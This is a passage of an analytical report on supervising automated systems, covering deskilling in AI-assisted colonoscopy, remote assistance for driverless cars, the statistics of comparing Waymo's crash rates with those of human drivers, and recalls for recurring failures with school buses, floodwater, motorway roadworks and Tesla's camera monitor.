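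Loss of skill is only one possible explanation, because the patients changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The researchers adjusted for age and sex but could not adjust for every difference between the two groups or for the effects of a busier clinic. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by chance.

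In the later period, doctors using the program found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it in the earlier period. Either the program failed to make up for a sudden loss of skill, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the first explanation and suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills it had already weakened. The second seems at least as plausible, because three months is a short time for doctors who have each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose skill.

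Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
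| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was that inexperienced doctors improved while they had the program. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were then 0.93 times the original odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A small loss is still possible, but one as large as in Poland, where the adjusted figure was 0.69, looks unlikely. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured slightly different things.

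The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that a separate study found no decline in unaided detection at one centre over three years, but the study's research team included developers of the AI system.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, recommend that hospitals regularly schedule work with the program off and track performance with and without it separately. In their reply, the Polish researchers described their study as hypothesis-generating. The recommendation is sensible even if the original finding is wrong, because a hospital needs to know how its doctors will perform when the software fails.

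### Drivers who have to take over

A driver may have only seconds to step in, while a radiologist can look at an image again. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control at 70 miles an hour (113 km/h), with no emergency. The slowest took about 26 seconds, enough time for the car to travel about 800 metres. Drivers took longer on average if they were reading. People respond faster to urgent warnings, but they may take the wheel before they understand the situation.

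That experiment resembles Level 3, where the car alerts the driver to take over. At Level 2 there may be no alert, and the driver has to notice that the car is about to make a mistake. Trent Victor and colleagues tested this on a track in 2018, with 76 drivers supervising a car that drove almost faultlessly for about half an hour and then failed to avoid an object in its path. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. Some had come to expect the car to avoid it.

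A camera that checks where the driver is looking could have caught the Uber operator watching a video in Tempe, but it would not have helped these 21 drivers. Drivers also have less reason to expect a failure when automation is reliable, so a developer can't assume that supervision will keep catching the same share of errors as the software improves.

### Remote assistance

Companies that run driverless cars employ remote staff to respond to requests from the cars. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). About half of the assistants worked in the Philippines. A car sends a request when it encounters something ambiguous, and the next available assistant answers. The assistants don't watch the cars continuously.

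Companies wrote letters to US senator Edward Markey describing what their assistants may do. The first is *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). The delays below are for one-way transmission and come from the letters and *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Markey's office.

| Company | What the assistant may do | Delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (lorries) | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
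| May Mobility | Suggest or approve manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved behaviour | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Tesla | Change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad (medians) |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | At worst 333 |

Waymo also has a tool that lets specially trained US staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. By the date of its letter, the company had used the tool only in training.

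The senator's office treats the longer delay from the Philippines as a safety risk. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 1.4 metres in the extra tenth of a second, which would matter if somebody in the Philippines were steering it. The delay matters less for advice, because the assistant also needs time to look at the scene and choose an answer. In its letter, Waymo gives the average total time as "a matter of seconds", and at the same speed a car covers 69 metres in five seconds. Remote assistance therefore can't prevent a sudden collision, and Waymo doesn't claim that it can.

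The companies also say their cars can reject bad advice. However, according to the senator's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from an assistant. A car requests help when it cannot interpret a scene confidently, so it may have difficulty detecting a wrong answer about that scene.

All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often assistants intervene. Without that figure, outsiders can't judge whether there are enough assistants. If each of Waymo's 3,000 cars asked one question an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, the work would keep about 25 assistants busy. But if 1,000 cars asked at once, 70 assistants would need about seven minutes to answer them. Waymo said that the San Francisco power cut in December 2025 caused a spike in requests and that some answers came late.

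*Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026) argues that what matters is whether the car and the remote assistant are safe together. Crash records from driverless miles already measure that combination, but only with the staffing in place at the time, so they become weaker evidence if a company later halves the number of assistants per car. Senator Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

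### Arranging the work

A hospital can keep a radiologist's errors independent of an AI program's by hiding the program's output until the radiologist has recorded a judgement. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tried this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who committed to an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, so the arrangement protects against bad advice but also loses some good advice. It saves no reading time, but it gives the hospital a continuous record of unaided performance, which would reveal any loss of skill.

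A hospital can save time by sending people only the uncertain cases, but this reduces errors only if people do better on those cases than the program would. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the program answered 700, getting seven wrong, and passed on the other 300, of which it would have got 43 wrong. If radiologists get 30 of those 300 wrong, the total falls from 50 errors to 37, but if they get 50 wrong, it rises to 57.

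Planted test cases help people stay attentive when real targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Partly for this reason, airport X-ray machines insert pictures of fake weapons into scans of real bags. A screening programme could do the same with old mammograms, including some with cancers that the AI is known to miss. If a reader found 45 of 50 such cancers, the 95% confidence interval for the share missed would be about 3% to 22%. That share accounts for the difference between 1% and 5% in the first example. The screening programme would have to make the planted cases indistinguishable from real ones and remove them before anyone contacts a patient.

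Explaining the program to its users has less support. According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. But a probability beside a mark can't draw attention to a cancer the program didn't mark. Sánchez also cites a trial in which doctors trained in AI still followed wrong advice.

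It is easier to justify limiting workload than to decide what the limit should be. In the eye-tracking experiment, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds for images with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more, so a program that marks more to avoid misses also takes up more of its readers' time. In their letters to Markey, Aurora said its remote assistants work 12-hour shifts, and Tesla said its assistants typically do 7.5 hours of active work. Neither letter gives error rates by hour of the shift, which a company would need to show that its limit is short enough.

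## Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Crash records from driverless miles measure how well the whole system performs, including perception, the planner, the fallbacks and the remote assistants. To compare a fleet with human drivers, a researcher divides its crashes by the miles it drove and does the same for people driving in the same places. Most of the work, and most of the disagreement, is in making sure both crash counts include the same kinds of events.

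### Building a fair rate

A driverless fleet's crash rate counts only its own cars' crashes and miles, so a fair human rate must count each car in a crash separately. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver had a crash after 100. The fair human figure is therefore one per 100 miles. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024), in *RAVE Checklist*, warn that some researchers have instead divided the number of crashes by the total miles driven. In the US, this makes human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are, because a crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average.

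Location matters even more. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where its cars drive, and 1.95 in Phoenix. A fleet that moved from Phoenix to San Francisco could therefore triple its crash rate without driving any worse. The comparison should also use similar roads and vehicles.

Reporting thresholds are the hardest thing to match. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Until June 2025 it covered crashes with any amount of damage, and Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers usually have to tell the police only about crashes that cause an injury or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and they fail to report more than half of all crashes. NHTSA has since raised its threshold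 closer to the police one, so a fall in reports after June 2025 may come from the new rule rather than better driving.

To account for crashes that human drivers don't report, researchers can add an estimate of them to the human total, count only the kinds of crash that usually get reported, or read each company report and judge whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. Counting only tow-aways can bias the comparison against automated cars, because companies send a truck for any car that can't resume driving itself, even if the only serious damage is to a sensor. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in which a tow truck removed only the automated car and 159 in which it removed the other vehicle.

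### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, read the reports. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers excluded 239 because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving or there was no real crash, and two more because the descriptions were incomplete, which left 736.

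The three researchers then judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company's name on the car. Two of them had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, or 22%. Waymo cars without a human driver were involved in 64 of these.

Those cars had 64 crashes in 49.957 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

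Almost all the uncertainty comes from the count of 64 driverless crashes, because the human count is so large. The standard 95% interval for a count of 64 independent events runs from 49.3 to 81.7. Dividing by the miles driven gives 0.99 to 1.64 crashes per million miles, which is 60% to 76% below the human rate and close to the published interval.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Difference |
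|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The Austin data are too limited to establish whether driverless cars crash more or less often than human drivers. Two crashes in so few miles are compatible with anything from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. For San Francisco, the same calculation gives a range of 4% to 58% below the human rate.

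The mix of cities made little difference to the pooled result, even though Waymo's miles and the human miles were split differently among them. Waymo drove mostly in Phoenix, while the largest share of human miles came from Phoenix and Los Angeles together. At each city's human crash rate, human drivers would have had about 192 crashes over Waymo's miles. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

The San Francisco comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage, because the human figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the denser city. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, cites a study of a driverless service in San Francisco. After its commercial launch, the service operated in areas where human crash rates were more than 30% above the county average. If the right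 human rate were 30% higher than the one IIHS used, Waymo's advantage in San Francisco would grow from 35% to 50%.

Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but errors are unlikely to explain the overall result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 203 crashes. For its count to reach that number, the researchers would have to have wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo incidents they judged too minor. As a check, Jang had a language model apply written criteria to the reports, and it labelled 26.8% of them "yes" or "maybe", compared with the researchers' 21.6%. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its rate would still be 61% below the human one.

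The study is less informative about particular kinds of crash. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle only twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. They were hit from behind 13 times, a rate 40% below the human one, but the interval just includes no difference. Their rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than that of human drivers, but they had only three such crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high.

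### Waymo's own results

Waymo's researchers mainly count crashes that cause an injury or set off an airbag, and they weight the human crash rates towards the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), their peer-reviewed study, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It found that Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions than human drivers (95% interval 87% to 99%), and that no type of crash was significantly more common. Crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths were 85% less frequent, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

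The company's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. The approximate counts below are worked back from the differences it publishes.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |

There were only three serious crashes, so the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this row until it has the police report. If six more cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be 84%.

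Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88, were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. It had only 48% fewer of these than human drivers would have had. At junctions, it had 15 injury crashes, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had.

These results mostly reflect recent driving. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's total at 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so the fleet drove another 100 million in the next six months. Waymo's earlier figures showed 92% fewer serious-injury crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes, so the advantage has persisted as the service has grown.

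Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars. It found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers in general. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These were liability claims made by other people, so they reflect responsibility for a crash better than a crash count does. But an injured driver may not claim, and claims may take a long time to settle.

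### Objections to the comparison

Waymo has a commercial interest in the results, and its employees wrote most of the studies. Peer review and downloadable data reduce the problem. Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* quotes Goodall, a researcher, who calls Waymo "the best of the companies doing this". IIHS did its own counting, but it relied on crash reports and mileage from Waymo. False mileage could explain the whole result only if Waymo's cars had driven about 16 million miles when the company reported 50 million.

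Hidden or slanted crash reports are a more realistic concern, since Cruise's early account to some regulators left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. NHTSA can investigate false reports, and an injured person or another driver often knows about the crash too, but slanted wording is harder to police. Jang identified 26 crashes in which the recorded damage indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. A language model that read only the companies' descriptions classified just seven of them that way. IIHS also used descriptions to decide which vehicle struck the other, so its finding that Waymo rarely hits other cars from behind needs support from other data. Jang's analysis of recorded damage provides some support, because it found about one rear-end crash in which the automated car struck another vehicle for every eight in which it was struck, while the numbers are equal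 among human drivers.

Another objection is that Waymo inflates the human crash rate by adding unreported crashes. For its injury benchmark, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to 74%. The airbag comparison still shows an 82% reduction without any such correction.

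Empty cars are a real source of bias in injury figures, because nobody inside can be hurt. About half of the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had no one on board. Jang measured the effect across all companies by comparing the share of crashes that injured anyone:

- 65.6% for human-driven vehicles
- 43.8% for driverless cars with passengers
- 28.1% for all driverless cars

Leaving out empty cars shrinks the gap in crash severity between human-driven and driverless cars from 37.5 to 21.8 percentage points, so empty cars account for about 42% of it. They can't explain the 68% reduction in crashes of all severities, which measures how often crashes happen, or the fall in airbag deployments, since Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

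Empty miles also add traffic. If a driverless taxi drove one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, the IIHS rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles would become 2.56 per million passenger-carrying miles. That is still 37% below the human rate per vehicle mile, though taxis with human drivers drive empty miles too.

The choice of human benchmark is partly a question of values. Beating the average driver doesn't show that Waymo's cars drive as well as a careful one, and there are no crash statistics for careful drivers. By the IIHS figures, careful drivers would need to crash less than a third as often as the average driver to match Waymo. Professional drivers are another possible benchmark. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used Uber and other ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, but it relied on reports to a state regulator that then covered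 only about one million driverless Waymo miles.

Driving conditions within a city can also differ by time of day. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night, so a benchmark that ignores the hour may be unfair to Waymo if its cars do more of their driving at that time. This can't be checked without matching data on human mileage by hour, which isn't available.

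None of these crash rates apply to motorways. Waymo's driverless cars didn't use motorways during the period IIHS studied, and the company still excludes them from its published comparison because it has too few motorway miles. IIHS removed motorway crashes and miles from the human data too, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out the roads where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes occurred. To match police data, Waymo also excludes crashes in which its car made no contact, such as one where its car made another driver swerve into a wall.

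Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about one in the 50 million miles Waymo drove. Waymo had none, but a fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have had a 33% chance of that result. Over 271 million miles, the human rate would produce about six fatal crashes, so only a count of zero or one would be clear evidence of a lower rate. Waymo includes deaths among its serious crashes but doesn't yet report them separately.

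The company has also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results make it more plausible that the software would reduce deaths, but reconstructing past crashes can't reveal new kinds of fatal crash that the software might cause.

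### Checking a new claim

The RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) contains 15 recommendations for studies like these. Researchers from universities, insurers, IIHS and driverless-car companies wrote it together, and its lead author works for Waymo. The industry's involvement is a reason for caution, but the checklist asks researchers to choose assumptions that underestimate the car's safety when they are unsure. A reader can apply its main points in this order:

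1. Find the exact claim. "Fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same cities" is testable, but "safer than humans" is too vague.
2. Check whether a person was behind the wheel. Supervised miles can't establish how safe the car is alone.
3. Check that both rates count vehicles in crashes and divide by the miles those vehicles drove.
4. Compare the reporting thresholds, and see how much the result changes under other reasonable assumptions.
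5. Compare the cities, roads, vehicles and years.
6. Look for a confidence interval, especially for results about one city or one type of crash.
7. Keep the conclusion to the severity measured. An 82% fall in injury crashes does not imply an 82% fall in deaths.
8. Convert miles per crash into crashes per mile.

The last step prevents the common mistake of treating equal increases in miles between crashes as equal improvements. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles between crashes cuts the crash rate by 50%, but going from 750,000 to 1,000,000 cuts it by only 25%.

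The checklist requires matching reporting thresholds and units but only recommends matching driving conditions. That seems too lenient, because human injury rates differ more than threefold between Phoenix and San Francisco.

### Companies that publish no mileage

The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026) reported that only Waymo voluntarily provided its driverless mileage. The other companies' crash counts therefore can't be turned into comparable rates.

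Zoox had ten crashes in the IIHS set that were serious enough to count, but its crash rate cannot be calculated without its mileage. Ten crashes in ten million miles would be one per million, better than Waymo, while ten in one million miles would be more than twice the human rate. None of the ten was recorded as driverless, so even with the mileage they would be little evidence of how Zoox's cars perform without a person on board.

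Tesla publishes the distance between collisions for its supervised system. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, such company disclosures generally use average human driving as the benchmark rather than a matched group of drivers or cars. Tesla's miles are also supervised, so its figures fail the second and fifth checks above. To assess Tesla's driverless taxis, researchers would need separate mileage figures for the taxis, by city and month, and a record of their crashes.

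The American order does not cover Chinese operators' crashes on Chinese roads. To compare their driverless cars with human drivers, researchers would need each company's total mileage, a complete list of its crashes with a known reporting threshold, and crash rates for human drivers in the same Chinese cities.

Crash reports without mileage can still be used to compare the mix of crash types. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The mix doesn't show how often cars crash, because a fleet that had every type of crash twice as often as human drivers would have the same mix. Most of the driverless crashes came from Waymo, so the result is weak evidence about smaller companies.

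Some researchers use crash data to estimate how much cars drive, assuming that a car is hit from behind in proportion to its driving. The IIHS figures suggest that this method would be unreliable for driverless cars. Waymo's cars struck another vehicle from behind twice and were struck 13 times, a ratio of 0.15. Measured by mileage, their rate of striking others was 0.09 times the human rate. The two figures differ because Waymo's cars were also struck less often per mile than human-driven cars, though both figures depend on just two crashes in which a Waymo car struck another vehicle. If another company's cars were struck more often, for example because they brake abruptly, the method would make them look safer than they are.

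IIHS wants NHTSA to require monthly mileage reports for each location, with supervised and driverless miles listed separately. It also wants clearer records of whether a remote worker was steering a car or only advising it. Waymo codes its driverless cars as having no operator, while Cruise coded its own as having a remote operator. A search of the federal data for cars with no operator would therefore miss every driverless Cruise crash, including the one in which the car dragged a pedestrian.

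## Finding recurring failures that crash rates miss

A driverless fleet can have a low crash rate and still repeat the same dangerous mistake every week. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA. Suppose a fleet driving that much wrongly passes a stopped school bus once every 200,000 miles, or about 520 times a year. If one pass in 1,000 injures a child, the fleet will injure a child about once every two years. At Waymo's overall crash rate, it would also have about 70 other injury crashes a year, so one more every two years would not stand out in the total.

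Mistakes repeat easily in a fleet because the cars all run much the same software. If one car misreads a row of cones, the next may misread it too, whereas some human drivers would probably read it correctly. Shared software also means that one update can correct every car at once. In the US, the formal way to correct a safety defect is a recall, which for Waymo means new software or new limits on where its cars may drive. Since December 2025, the company has filed recalls over school buses, flooded roads, closed motorway lanes (twice) and police hand signals.

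### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights or swings out its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In 2025 a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October and judged that other such incidents had very probably occurred, given how many miles Waymo's cars drive.

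Waymo's engineers traced the behaviour to an August software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do, according to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA. A car would stop for a bus, or begin to, and then wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus. An older rule required it to get out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, so it drove on. Perception had worked well enough to make the car stop, but the software then misclassified what the bus was doing, and the planner ranked not blocking buses above staying still.

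The older rule had caused no such trouble until the prediction software changed. The mistake came after the car stopped, so a tester who checked only whether it stopped could have passed the new release. Replaying recorded bus encounters through both versions might have exposed the mistake, but only if each replay ran until the bus had switched off its lights.

Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring, without a police citation, and updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles and claimed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*.

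By then the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating during student pickup and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company on 24 November whether it had done so. Waymo was evidently still operating at those times on 12 January 2026, when one of its cars passed a bus that was loading students at 7:55 a.m.

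NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of that incident, which came after the fix and happened differently. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", although the red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

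This time a person misinterpreted the scene, and the planner acted on the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained what the assistant could see. But the design seems to rely too much on one person's answer, since asking a second assistant would have added only seconds. Waiting for a bus usually delays a car by a minute or so, while moving off may kill a child, so the same weighing of consequences that applies to braking suggests the planner should need very strong evidence before it moves.

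### Whether the school-bus fix worked

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the defect. NHTSA found that most of the reported school-bus incidents had happened after Waymo finished the recall update. The query covers 2,895 vehicles (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

The finding is serious, but the update may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period after the fix was much longer. Suppose a fleet had 20 incidents in the two months before an update and 27 in the nine school months after it. Most of the incidents would have come after the update, yet the monthly rate would have fallen from ten to three. NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents or how many stopped buses the cars encountered,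 so outsiders can't calculate the real rates.

Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, though schools were on holiday for part of that period. A citation also requires somebody to record the violation and act on it, and the first case Waymo found in 2025 had not led to one.

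It is harder to determine whether human drivers illegally pass stopped school buses more often than Waymo's cars do. If they do, replacing them with Waymo's cars makes children safer even before the problem is fixed. Testing this would require the share of stopped buses that each group illegally passes on similar roads. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, instead cited 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers have. Children crossing in front of a bus are a tiny share of all pedestrians, so that figure is weak evidence about their safety.

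### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), again Waymo's own account, describes the defect as slowing for floodwater on faster roads without stopping.

The perception system therefore detected the hazard, and the failure came after detection. The software may have underestimated the probability that the water was dangerous, which would be a failure of interpretation, or the planner may have treated stopping on a fast road as the greater risk. Waymo has not said which, and it left the field for the cause blank.

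Waymo restricted its cars the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles. The restriction was a sensible first step, but it depends on predicting where water will collect, and a car may still have trouble when the prediction is wrong. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that the final remedy was still being developed and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

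### Closed motorway lanes

The clearest case of a failure returning after a recall occurred on motorways, which Waymo excludes from its published crash comparison, so even a collision in a closed motorway lane would not have changed those figures. The first two rows below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the incident counts in the last row come from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

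| Dates in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks | Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how the cars learn of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active roadworks | Waymo restricted motorway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles, began updating them on 16 June and began to resume on 25 June |
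| 1 October to 9 November | Eight closed-lane incidents by 6 November, then three more on 9 November | California barred Waymo from its motorways, and Waymo stopped using motorways nationwide |

In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs, so perception or interpretation failed. In the Bay Area incidents, Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the roadworks, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. The second cause would be a planning failure. The June update addressed both causes and made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in roadworks. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a closure.

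The new incidents might have happened because the update missed one of the original causes, or because the cars met a kind of closure that Waymo had not tested. Waymo has not published enough detail to tell which. To judge how much the update helped, an assessor would also need to know how many closures the cars handled correctly.

The three cars on 9 November entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that, in a separate incident that week, a Waymo car appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove on the hard shoulder. It may have mistaken the police manoeuvre for ordinary slow traffic, but nobody has published the cause.

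California's Department of Motor Vehicles concluded that Waymo's driverless motorway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety", because its cars kept entering roadworks where people were present. The department banned these operations from 11 November until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. At the end of November it had no final remedy and was keeping its cars off motorways as an interim measure.

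On the same day, Waymo filed a recall of the same size for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed them by hand. Waymo had already fixed the fault. Again, the cars stopped correctly but then moved too soon, as Cruise's taxi did after hitting a pedestrian. No public information shows whether Waymo's cars misread the gestures or recognised them and moved anyway.

### Eleven entries without a collision

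Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the eleven lane incidents and that there were no collisions. That is good news for the people in the roadworks, but it is weak evidence about the danger. If the entries are independent, the formula for tests without a failure gives a 95% upper limit on p, the chance that an entry causes a collision:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 0.24

The eleven incidents therefore rule out only a collision chance above about 24% per entry. If one entry in 20 caused a collision, there would still be a 57% chance of seeing none in eleven. The evidence is weaker than this because the three cars on 9 November entered the same closure, and counting them as one trial raises the limit to about 28%.

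To show in this way that fewer than one entry in 1,000 causes a collision, the fleet would have to enter closed lanes about 3,000 times without a collision. Regulators should not wait for that evidence, so the better measure is how often the cars enter closed lanes, whether or not they crash.

A company that looks hard for its mistakes may file more recalls than one that does not, so a recall is not in itself a bad sign. Waymo described its school-bus recall as part of a commitment to continuous improvement. A second recall for the same type of mistake is more worrying, because the company had judged the first fix good enough for its vehicles to return to the road.

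### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) relies on cameras, and the driver is responsible for taking over. When Tesla began dropping radar in 2021, it added a runtime monitor to detect when glare, fog or dust degraded the cameras' view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until just before impact. In the additional crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the system had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

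Perception and its monitor therefore failed together, which is likely when both depend on the same cameras. The driver was the last safeguard, but the system gave little or no warning that the driver was needed.

The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it in June 2024 and began work on an improved monitor the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla also told the agency that problems with its data and labels had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, so nine is probably an undercount.

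NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis that month, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The case covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode and for the distances at which its system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The request also covered everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title suggests that some Tesla staff saw a safety benefit in radar, but the document's contents are not public.

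NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions. NHTSA has not announced a recall since. The mileage would let the agency calculate crash rates for each mode, but it would also need to know how much of that mileage was in poor visibility to compare the system with human drivers in glare or fog.

### What redacted crash reports hide

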